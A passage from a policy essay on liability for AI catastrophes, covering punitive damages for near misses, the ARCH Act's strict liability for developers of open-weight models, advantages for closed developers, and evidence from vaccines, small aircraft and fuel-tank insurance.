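American law makes such an award difficult. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. The Constitution also limits excessive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary compensation, but in Weil's example they are 200 times as large. A state legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not remove the constitutional limit.

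A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil recognises that this is hard, but argues that regulators face the same problem earlier and with less information, since a jury knows how the system failed.

The method also depends on smaller accidents happening first. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems caused an accident like the drug trial, a developer would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for creating a $2 billion risk. Weil accepts that his approach works poorly if such accidents are unlikely. In the discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a supporter of the proposal concedes that developers might concentrate on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk.

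Punitive damages for near misses are also hard to combine with conditional liability. The ARCH Act would leave the drug trial to ordinary law because the harm was too small, and would reserve strict liability for disasters that might bankrupt the developer. Weil wants to impose the large award while the developer can still pay, but A could not afford a $2 billion award even then.

### Does liability favour closed developers?

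A closed developer keeps control of its model, so it has more ways to reduce its liability after release. An August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers argued that uncertain liability therefore puts open developers at a disadvantage. It also warned of a "regulatory cliff", where a developer whose model passes a threshold suddenly faces duties that courts and officials interpret in very different ways, often based on what closed developers do.

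This advantage may be fair. If monitoring prevents some disasters, a developer that monitors its model should expect to pay less. But the law could favour closed developers even when doing so makes no one safer, for example if a rich company can afford lawyers and insurance that an equally careful open developer cannot. That could leave businesses dependent on a few suppliers.

The ARCH Act's high thresholds are a partial answer, because they exclude most open developers. Three years ago, Fernandez's paper for the Future of Life Institute proposed a rule that would have covered many more of them: strict liability for general-purpose systems above 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the ARCH Act's figure. Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 would all have exceeded that level. Fernandez accepted an exemption for purely academic use but opposed a general one for open-source AI,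 partly because a developer cannot withdraw a published model from people who misuse it.

The exemption for integrators also helps start-ups that build products on A's weights, but they can use those weights only if A is still willing to publish them.

Liability also cannot deal with every harm from open releases. Weil imagines a case in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI then rushes out a system that causes harm. No court could plausibly make Meta pay for that, so he suggests some direct regulation of open-source AI may be necessary. The AI Frontiers commentary allows for a requirement for outside testing before release, if necessary, along with a written explanation of the decision to publish.

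### Developers beyond the court's reach

An American liability law would have the least influence on some of the strongest open-weight developers, because they are in China. A laboratory with no American assets might ignore a judgment against it. Weil thinks a treaty to enforce foreign court judgments would help a great deal, but accepts that the United States and China might not agree to one.

If conditional liability led American laboratories to release fewer models, American businesses could switch to Chinese ones. The ARCH Act would not discourage this, because Company C would be exempt whichever model it chose. The European directive gives Company C more reason to be careful, since it is liable for defects in whatever model it chooses and may want a supplier that can pay its share.

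Strict liability could still prevent some harm. If an American laboratory was about to publish a model with a dangerous ability that no other open model had, delaying it by even six months would give defenders time to prepare. The benefit would be much smaller if an equally capable Chinese model was already available. Liability could also deter foreign developers that have customers or money in the United States.

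### Should responsibility follow control?

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) proposes making each company responsible for the decisions it controls. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source program for building websites, and supports open-weight models. The developer would be responsible for testing and release, the site that distributes the weights for showing where they came from, the product builder for what the system is allowed to do, and the user for deliberate misuse. He compares this with drink-driving laws, which set limits for drivers but in many American states can also make a bar liable for serving someone who is visibly drunk.

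If C's software caused the blackout by sending ten-minute-old readings to a model that was working properly, C should be liable under Buytaert's principle, but the ARCH Act would make A pay. The victims could still bring ordinary claims against C, but they might not bother if they could recover everything more easily from A.

The principle leads to a different result if a criminal uses A's weights to attack the grid. The criminal is to blame, but he is unlikely to be able to pay. A alone decided to publish the weights, and that may have been the last point at which a law-abiding company could have prevented the attack. Buytaert himself recognises that release could be the last moment of meaningful control over a model that makes catastrophes much easier. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of such an open model, but he expected one eventually.

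Control is therefore a good reason to make developers liable for catastrophic misuse, but not to exempt integrators from liability for failures in their own products. A legislature could keep the ARCH Act's strict liability for developers and still let them recover part of the cost from an integrator that ignored an obvious safeguard. Victims would be no worse off, and C would have a stronger reason to install the safeguard.

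### Evidence from other industries

No country has tried strict liability for AI catastrophes, so the closest evidence comes from industries with smaller and more frequent accidents. Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits probably drove some useful vaccines off the American market. He cites research by the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that companies developed several new vaccines after Congress shielded manufacturers from most claims. Like open models, vaccines benefit many people who never pay their makers. But the lawsuits concerned injuries to individual patients, and a catastrophe threshold would exclude most of those.

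A study of small aircraft gives some support to the argument about control. In 1994 Congress exempted their manufacturers from most claims over aircraft more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that aircraft were less likely to have accidents once the exemption applied, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Integrators might similarly take less care if they expect the developer to pay. The comparison is imperfect because careless pilots, unlike software companies, risk their own lives.

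Lawsuits can also reveal dangers that a manufacturer has missed or hidden. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that investigations by victims' lawyers helped start car recalls. With an open-weight model, such an investigation could at least keep the same fault out of the next version. Strict liability might reduce this benefit, because victims who do not have to prove carelessness have less reason to investigate it.

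The best evidence for compulsory insurance may come from petrol stations, whose underground tanks can leak into drinking water. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied what happened when Michigan stopped paying for clean-ups from a state fund and station owners had to rely on private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20%. Insurers could compare thousands of tanks and knew which kinds leaked most often. They would have far less evidence for pricing the risk that a newly published model will cause a catastrophe.
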